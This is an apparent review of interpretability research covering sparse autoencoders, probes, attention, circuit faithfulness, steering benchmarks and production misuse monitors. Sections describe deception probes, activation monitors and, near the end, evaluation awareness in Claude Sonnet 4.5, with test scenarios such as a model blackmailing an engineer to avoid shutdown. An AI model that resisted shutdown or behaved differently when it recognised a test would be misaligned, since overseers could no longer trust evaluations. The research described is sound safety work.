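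The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many features may also contain something that their parts don't capture. The team studied two small models and did not test the largest SAEs. Still, the results are good evidence that making dictionaries bigger is not enough to find a model's true units. The team recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

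### Random baselines

A method that works on a trained model should do worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of similar size, trained SAEs on these random models, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each.

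In many settings, the label scores for the random models were similar to those for the trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance in a control where the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

These results make sense because even a random model gives the same word a similar activation each time. An SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a label such as "the word Dallas" is easy to write and check. The researchers also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. The SAEs had therefore found something in the trained models that the label scores did not measure.

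A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays replies from other interpretability researchers, who considered the results valid but thought the labelling procedure partly explained them. Chen later found that simple counts can beat fuzzing tests, which is another reason to distrust these scores, although Heap and colleagues found a similar pattern with detection. The gap between trained and random models was also clearer for small models, which agrees with the original one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues.

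Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

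For real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, the team trained SAEs with three kinds of restriction:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps the random directions it started with, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps its random directions, and training adjusts the decoder and the thresholds.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* can change, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

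The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 compared with 0.90 for labels, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for changing one fact without affecting others. The study's main claim that random baselines match trained SAEs rests on these figures.

However, soft-frozen directions are only partly random. A direction can consist of 0.8 times its starting point plus 0.6 times something learned, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with the learned direction. That is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are almost at right angles. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse. Their reconstructions explained about 60% of the variance instead of 85%, and a frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 for changing facts. But a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts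 in one setting, where both scored 0.70.

The team describes its work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that two measures in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, were too unreliable to use, and that the others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

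### Information that the model does not use

Probes need a baseline too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dallas" might always be in class A and "Oakland" in class B. Because the labels have no meaning, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word belongs to which class. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity:

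selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one gets 70% on the control task and the other gets 93%. Their selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 27 and 4 percentage points, so the second probe's success is weaker evidence of what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, which can memorise more easily.

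High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information, which may only be left over from earlier layers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe that detects truth in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true.

They used an SAE with 16,384 features to divide the probe's score into parts:

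w · x ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Here w is the probe's direction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The team ranked features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely each aligns with the probe. It then ranked them using gradients, which estimate how strongly each feature affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

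The researchers then ablated features from both rankings, features that were high only in the probe's ranking, and random features. They counted how often the model changed its answer:

| Ablated features | Main test | Average of five data samples | New statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

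With 54 features from both rankings, the model changed its answer in 27% of cases. Ablating the features that were high only in the probe's ranking affected the probe's score more than the model's answer. So some of what the probe detected had little influence on the model's decision.

The gap is less dramatic than the title suggests. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, which gave those features an advantage. On new statements, the gap shrank to less than four percentage points. The probe's ranking also ignored how active each feature was, although an inactive feature contributes nothing to the score, however well it aligns. When the team took activity into account, the chosen features changed 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%. The experiments therefore show that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, but not that the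 whole probe is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Ablating the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False", whichever was correct, so it didn't make the model more honest.

SAE features have the same problem when researchers choose them by correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observing a model on ordinary prompts generally can't determine how it will respond when someone changes its activations. An intervention can push an activation in a direction in which it never varied on those prompts, so the observations contain no information about the model's response.

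Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top feature in a standard statistical ranking hardly changed this probability, but ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403.

The researchers chose that example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider tests support it. Across four combinations of a language model and an SAE, they predicted whether ablating a feature would make the right answer more or less likely. Gradients, used much as in attribution patching, gave the right direction in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect. Linear probes gave the right direction in only 17–35%. Their accuracy can fall below 50% because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier tokens.

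A reproducible feature doesn't necessarily control behaviour. After Delisle and Tan corrected their feature ranking for massive activations, they patched the top-ranked features to make models switch between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but reached only 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers began disputing whether attention shows what causes a model's predictions before most work on individual transformer heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers that read a passage with a recurrent network and then combined the words with one attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with high weights should matter most, and very different weights should change the prediction. They found that the weights often correlated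 only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and they could find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

For example, suppose two tokens have the same value vector. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly think the model relied more on one token than the other.

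Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example, whereas a trained model has to compute its weights by a rule that works for all examples. They therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. The resulting weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler classifier, which suggests that ordinary attention had captured useful information about the task. On some datasets, though, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, so the learned weights could explain little about the model's predictions.

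The two papers partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. Attention weights can be one plausible explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one. In transformers, the weights explain even less on their own because earlier layers have already moved information between tokens. One example is the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" to "a".

### Self-repair and the choice of ablation

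Interventions on heads also have a weakness, because later components may compensate when a researcher removes a head. This is called self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were an early example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that self-repair also happens when researchers remove an entire attention layer from a larger model.

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, and other components add 1.4 more than before once it is removed. Removing the head then lowers the difference by only 0.6, so the head seems less than a third as important as it normally is.

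Self-repair can happen without dedicated backup heads because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its logits. If removing a head shortens the residual stream vector from length 10 to 9, rescaling enlarges all the other contributions by 11%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models and estimated that rescaling could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. The amount of self-repair varied a lot between prompts, which makes it hard to correct for.

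The results of a circuit test also depend on what researchers put in place of a removed component. Zero ablation removes even information that is the same on every prompt, mean ablation keeps that information, and patching introduces information from another prompt. Each choice therefore tests whether the circuit can do a slightly different task.

Circuit scores often compare the circuit with both the full model and a model in which everything has been replaced:

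faithfulness = (circuit − everything replaced) / (full model − everything replaced)

If the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, faithfulness is 75% when the fully altered model scores 0, but 50% when it scores 2. In practice, the circuit's own score also changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor choices of this kind had large effects on the scores of published circuits. The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit.

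Rankings of SAE features are equally sensitive. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each feature's strength with random values from its usual range. Only 4% of the top 50 features reappeared with another seed when they did this at every token, compared with 83% when they did it only where the feature was already active.

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to compare methods under the same conditions, with four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds circuits, using circuits of many sizes so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. Attribution-based methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best.

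The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the state in the Dallas prompt. The best method used examples of the desired result to learn which directions to exchange. SAE features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation. This is a more direct failure than a low label score, because the test measures whether the features can isolate something the model uses. Later that year, participants in a shared task based on the benchmark improved circuit finding further by combining several methods.

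### New kinds of data and new combinations

A method can pass all these tests on familiar prompts and fail elsewhere. Probes can fail this way when they learn a shortcut from their training examples. If all the deceptive examples are role-playing prompts and all the honest ones are plain questions, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting role play. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes had relied on the format of the task. Contrastive pairs reduce this risk only for the differences that the researcher thought to control.

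New combinations of familiar concepts can also cause errors, even when every label is correct. In the earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions, suppose a probe for concept one is trained on only two kinds of activation: (0.5, 0.87), from concepts one and two together, and (−1, 0), from concepts two and three. The probe that separates these as widely as possible uses the direction (0.87, 0.5), which gives scores of about 0.87 and −0.87 and a threshold of 0. It classifies all the training examples correctly. But concepts one and three together give (0.5, −0.87), which scores 0, exactly at the threshold, so the score doesn't indicate whether concept one is present.

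*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes and SAEs with up to 10,000 artificial concepts. Both did worse on concept combinations that were missing from their training data. An SAE's encoder learns one fixed calculation for all activations, so it can come to rely on which concepts usually occur together.

The researchers' remedy is to work out the features separately for each activation x, by finding the strengths h that minimise

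½‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The columns of W are the dictionary's directions. An algorithm starts with all strengths at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them slightly to keep most at zero, until they settle. This takes much more computation than one pass through an encoder, but it doesn't depend on which combinations appeared in training.

It can also recover more concepts from the same activation. The formulas of Garg and colleagues, with constants left out, imply that linear probes need about 20,000 dimensions to read 100 active concepts out of a million, while a method like this needs about 920. Many language models have activations with about 4,000 dimensions.

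With the true dictionary, inference for each input was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size tested. Applying it to a dictionary learned by an SAE hardly improved the results, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong. A dictionary learned with the slower method gave 92% accuracy with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, this method also failed to learn good directions and did worse than the probe. Replacing the encoder is therefore not enough, because the main obstacle is finding the right dictionary.

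On Gemma-2-2B, the slower method averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for ordinary probes and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. These tests used familiar kinds of text because no public natural-language benchmark withholds combinations of concepts. The method is therefore practical for a real model, but its advantage on new combinations remains unproven outside artificial data.

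There is less evidence about whether findings on heads and circuits hold on new data. The head for years in Claude 3.5 Haiku was narrower than its first examples suggested, and an attribution graph describes a single prompt by design. To claim more, researchers have to repeat the interventions on other prompts, including prompts unlike the ones where they found the mechanism.

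## Detecting and steering known concepts

Many practical tasks start with a concept someone has already chosen. For example, a company may want to flag personal data in the messages its chatbot handles, or make the chatbot mention baseball in every answer. The company can describe the concept and collect or generate examples of it, but still needs a detector that works on new text or a reliable way to change the model's output.

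Supervised methods should have an advantage here because they use the examples to find the direction itself. An SAE's directions come from training without labels, so the examples can only help to select and weight them. The SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues compute

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_k z_k + b

Each zᵢ is the strength of a selected feature and each vᵢ is a learned weight. While a feature is active, its strength is a linear function of the activation, so if all k features are active, the formula describes a linear probe whose direction is a weighted sum of k encoder directions. A plain probe can use any direction, including those that are not weighted sums of these k.

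This restriction could still help when labels are scarce or wrong. With 16 weights instead of 4,096, a probe has fewer ways to separate a few examples by chance. If the SAE's features match real concepts, an SAE probe might also rely less on accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new kinds of text.

### Detection under difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this argument on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether one sentence followed logically from another. They used the last token's activation at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

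"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods improves results. For each dataset, it selected the method that did best on validation examples and measured that method's AUROC on separate test examples. Selecting by test score would have made almost any extra method look helpful, because the method would be chosen only where it happened to score higher. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

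The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

- *Scarce data*: they trained on as few as two examples.
- *Class imbalance*: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- *Label noise*: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- *Changed text*: for eight datasets, they tested the probes on altered material, such as translations, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

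SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or noise. They often did worse than logistic regression when the text was changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

These results seemed to conflict with a 2024 study by Anthropic researchers that found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. That study used each feature's highest strength across all tokens instead of its strength on the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Much of this apparent advantage came from using more tokens, since the ordinary probes still used only the last one. Once the ordinary probes could use attention pooling,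 the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

SAE probes did better than logistic regression in one unusual case. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. The researchers noticed the bad labels through this feature, although they later found that logistic regression could reveal them too.

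Better SAEs may not change the overall result. Among eight SAE designs published over about 14 months, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers add that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

### Harmful intent in new kinds of prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which focuses on one concept, whether a user intends harm. They trained probes for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests in unfamiliar forms and harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as finding synonyms for its words.

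A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, contrary to the team's expectation. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on SAE reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds. A small error on ordinary text can therefore accompany a larger loss in situations where a monitor is most needed.

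The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to improve the linear probe's training data. An SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes well, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. A linear probe trained on the uncorrected data could have learned to rely on this difference. Even so, the results contributed to the team's decision to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

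### Personal data and conversation topics

The best case for SAE probes comes from a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The SAE probes generalised from synthetic training data to real data "much better than other probes". Smith and colleagues had looked for this kind of advantage and not found it. But Goodfire's main claim is about other probes as a group, so it does not by itself establish an advantage over a well-tuned linear probe.

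Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than using a language model as a judge and perform comparably. A plain probe also avoids running a second language model and needs even less computation than an SAE probe, so the saving is not evidence for SAEs in particular.

In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (November 2026), Mallagundla and Patel tested SAEs on a task with more than two classes. Their system labels each token of a chatbot's answer with one of seven business topics, such as legal or financial matters, to detect when the answer changes subject. They trained it on 7,000 synthetic conversations and tested it on another 1,500, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. For each token, the system takes 150 SAE features from each of ten layers and passes them to a small neural network that also uses earlier tokens.

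The baseline was the same kind of network trained on the original activations. It was not a plain linear probe, so the study does not show whether the task needed such a complex detector. On the larger model, with features chosen by how much their average strength differed between topics, the results were:

| Type of network | F1 with SAE features | F1 with original activations | Network size with SAE features | Network size with original activations |
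|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 2.1 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 3.6 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.4 million | 7.6 million |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and sizes are given in parameters. Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the SAE is not needed for accuracy but keeps the detector small. The reduction is smaller when the SAE is included, because computing the 1,500 chosen features takes another 3.84 million parameters. The transformer version then has 5.2 million parameters instead of 7.6 million. The difference in network size comes entirely from the width of the input, so another way of compressing the activations might reduce it as much.

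People can inspect the SAE version's inputs by name. But Mallagundla and Patel cite a September 2026 guide from Goodfire that recommends against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance.

### Steering against simple baselines

The natural baseline for steering is a prompt, since a developer can ask a model to talk about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning, SAEs and several kinds of learned direction on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from the automated labels of public SAE features. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 training examples written by a language model, while the standard SAE method used the feature that the label came from.

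To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while they changed its activations. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A method that repeats the word "baseball" until the answer makes no sense therefore scores 0. The best steering strength differs between concepts, so the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept on five instructions, then tested the best one on five others.

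| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the given label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

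Prompting steered best, and SAEs did worse than difference of means at both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE features, probably because the tilt that helps logistic regression classify makes its direction worse for steering. A developer who needs both a detector and a steering direction may therefore need a separate vector for each.

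The SAE scored poorly at detection mostly because the wrong feature was chosen. Using the labelled examples to choose the feature closed about 90% of the gap to the linear probe, but slightly lowered the steering score. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weak automated labels explain at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

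### What changed in the replies

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many features with suitable labels are poor choices for steering. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, and others mainly affect the output. A feature that was active on the word "primary" failed to steer the model towards that word. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature that promoted "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

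To find features of the second kind, the researchers multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's final matrix and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then steer with the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the highest-ranked of those tokens:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with steering − P without steering

If steering makes "hair" the top prediction, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. Computing the score takes one extra run of the model for each feature and needs no labelled data.

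The researchers then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out features with low output scores:

| Result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the new test, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
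| Prompting in *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but filtering accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three-quarters of the increase was there before they removed any features, which they suggest might be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. Within their own experiment, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

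Filtering also removes concepts from the SAE average but not from the averages for the other methods, so the table does not show how those methods would do on the remaining concepts. A developer who needs to steer towards a particular concept cannot drop it just because its feature has a low output score. The output score is a good way to avoid features that won't work, but the experiment does not show that SAEs match supervised methods on concepts a developer has chosen.

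In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) instead took their concepts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched SAE features with tags by how often each feature was active in posts with that tag, removed rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
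|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automated labels of SAE features | The same labels, without those of low-scoring features | Tags that users gave to forum posts |
| Choice of features | The feature behind each label | The same features, filtered by output score | The 50 best matches between features and tags |
| Supervised baselines | Tested on the same concepts | Scores from *AxBench* | Scores from *AxBench* |
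| Prompting | Tested on the same concepts | Score from *AxBench* | Tested again on the new concepts |

With these features, steering on several forums came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features, using the labels those features originally had, and got results similar to the weak ones in *AxBench*. The improvement therefore came mainly from the choice of features and concepts, not from a difference in how they ran the test.

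The new study lists choosing a separate strength for each feature as another change, and says *AxBench* used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues, who created *AxBench*, report that they also chose a strength for each concept. The new study did have more data for this choice, with 20 instructions per feature instead of ten.

Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on the original labels, which suggests that the tags were easier concepts. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but the researchers did not test it on them. Their study is good evidence that *AxBench* understated how well accurately labeled SAE features can steer, but it does not show that SAEs beat fine-tuning or prompting on the same concepts.

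SAEs have also had mixed results at removing behaviours or knowledge from a model. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which ablating SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data was scarce. In another experiment they cite, SAEs were less effective than the baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

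### Predicting which features steer

Trying every feature at many strengths takes time, so researchers have looked for faster ways to predict which ones will work for steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two transcoder features that were both active on the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

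The difference became clear from the later features each connected to. The ineffective feature connected to features for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to have the effect. The researchers scored the rank of the correct feature as

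normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457, little better than random. Adding the tokens that each feature promoted made almost no difference. Adding the feature's connections to later features instead improved the score to 0.381, and using all three kinds of information improved it to 0.355. This result is preliminary and comes from only ten groups, but it supports Arad and colleagues' point that what activates a feature poorly predicts what the feature does.

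Other 2026 studies also advise against choosing features by correlation alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Features whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so it may help to add related features that the ranking missed.

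Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the similarity of a feature's decoder direction to its neighbours partly predicts the steering strength it needs. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in magnitude and weakened in later layers. These measurements could help narrow the search, but researchers still have to test the chosen features on the model.

### Probes in production

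Probes have had their clearest practical success in monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because security professionals often ask legitimate questions that look similar. The team compared probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read and classified the prompt.

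The main measure was a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack:

| Classifier | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| The team's selected attention probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |
| Plain linear probe with mean pooling | 6.18% |

The selected probe cost over 10,000 times less than a language-model classifier. It missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3% for Gemini.

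The team reduced such errors by using the probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify those with intermediate probe scores. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. One version did better than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

These findings informed the misuse probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, not live use. Anthropic researchers describe a similar arrangement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), with a low-compute linear probe as the first stage before a larger classifier.

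More complex probes can be more accurate than a language model that reads the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score can depend on earlier messages. The researchers trained it on over a million labelled pieces of text from conversations with AI agents.

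Alfano and colleagues set the probe and a monitor based on the Kimi K3 language model to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the Kimi K3 monitor. The probe may have benefited from learning the labelling policy, because the same automated procedure labelled its training and test data. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed text generation by 0.6%, but it needed one extra graphics processor. They built it into two widely used programs for running language models.

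The most accurate of these monitors are nonlinear. The selected Gemini probe includes a small neural network, and the Beam probe is a recurrent neural network. Like linear probes, they learn one chosen concept from labelled activations. Their results support supervised detection more than the claim that a single direction is enough to detect a concept.

### Where heads and circuits help

Attention-head and circuit analysis rarely appear in these comparisons because they are designed to explain how a model produces a behaviour. A monitor must score any text quickly, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt and a person has to interpret it. A head's attention weights are available for every prompt, but the same head may do unrelated things in different texts. Steering doesn't require an explanation either, since a developer can write a prompt or add a direction without knowing how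 the model will use it.

Circuits can help when a developer wants to remove one influence on a model's decision and keep the others. Kantamneni and colleagues cite 2024 work that used circuits of SAE features to find and remove bias in classifiers. A probe could detect that a classifier represents a person's gender, but a circuit can also show which features carry that information into the decision.

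Head analysis can similarly narrow an intervention. In Anthropic's study of multiple-choice questions, changing the queries of some middle-layer heads was enough to restore correct answers.

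## Finding what nobody has labelled: audits and discovery

An auditor checking a new model for unwanted behaviour often doesn't know what concept to look for and has no examples of it, unlike a company that wants to flag personal data. If the model has learned to put chocolate in every recipe, nobody will have trained a probe for that, because nobody expected it. Discovery means finding the concepts that matter without being able to name them in advance.

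### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference explains why SAEs do badly in some studies and well in others. In tests of detection and steering, researchers choose the concept in advance. They might choose "basketball player", for example, and compare ways of detecting it. In the studies where SAEs did well, researchers were trying to find the concepts, such as which properties of a headline attract readers.

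Here, "unknown" means only that the researcher did not know the answer beforehand. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise.

According to the paper, probes have an advantage on known concepts because they can use information that SAE reconstructions lose, and prompting has an advantage because models are trained to follow instructions. Neither advantage helps a researcher who doesn't know what to label or ask for.

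The main positive example is a 2025 study by Movva and others, which looked for hypotheses in collections of text such as news headlines:

1. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts.
2. They selected the features whose strengths best predicted how much engagement a headline received.
3. A language model labelled those features, and each label became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention protests receive more engagement".

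This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or direct prompting of a language model. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once the SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for it directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses half of all headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it could still lead researchers to the right hypothesis.

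Hypotheses that pass a significance test still need testing on new data, because a large dictionary produces many coincidences. If a researcher tests 30,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,500 will pass by chance.

The paper acknowledges that the most important problems may involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery would matter less. It also leaves open whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery inside a model, since probes were never designed for that task. Audits of commercial models are a harder test.

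### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, developers place it in invented situations that give it a chance to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The results are less informative if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the model's safety tests, describes training an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers then ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model, and ranked the SAE's features by how much their average strength had increased.

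This ranking required no list of concepts. On tests of misbehaviour, the ten features that increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. For one set of tests, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase there could not be a reaction to the model's own statements about being tested.

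The same lists also contained features for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files, so a person still had to decide which changes mattered. The concept was also not entirely unknown, because the model had begun to mention more often in its written answers that it was being tested.

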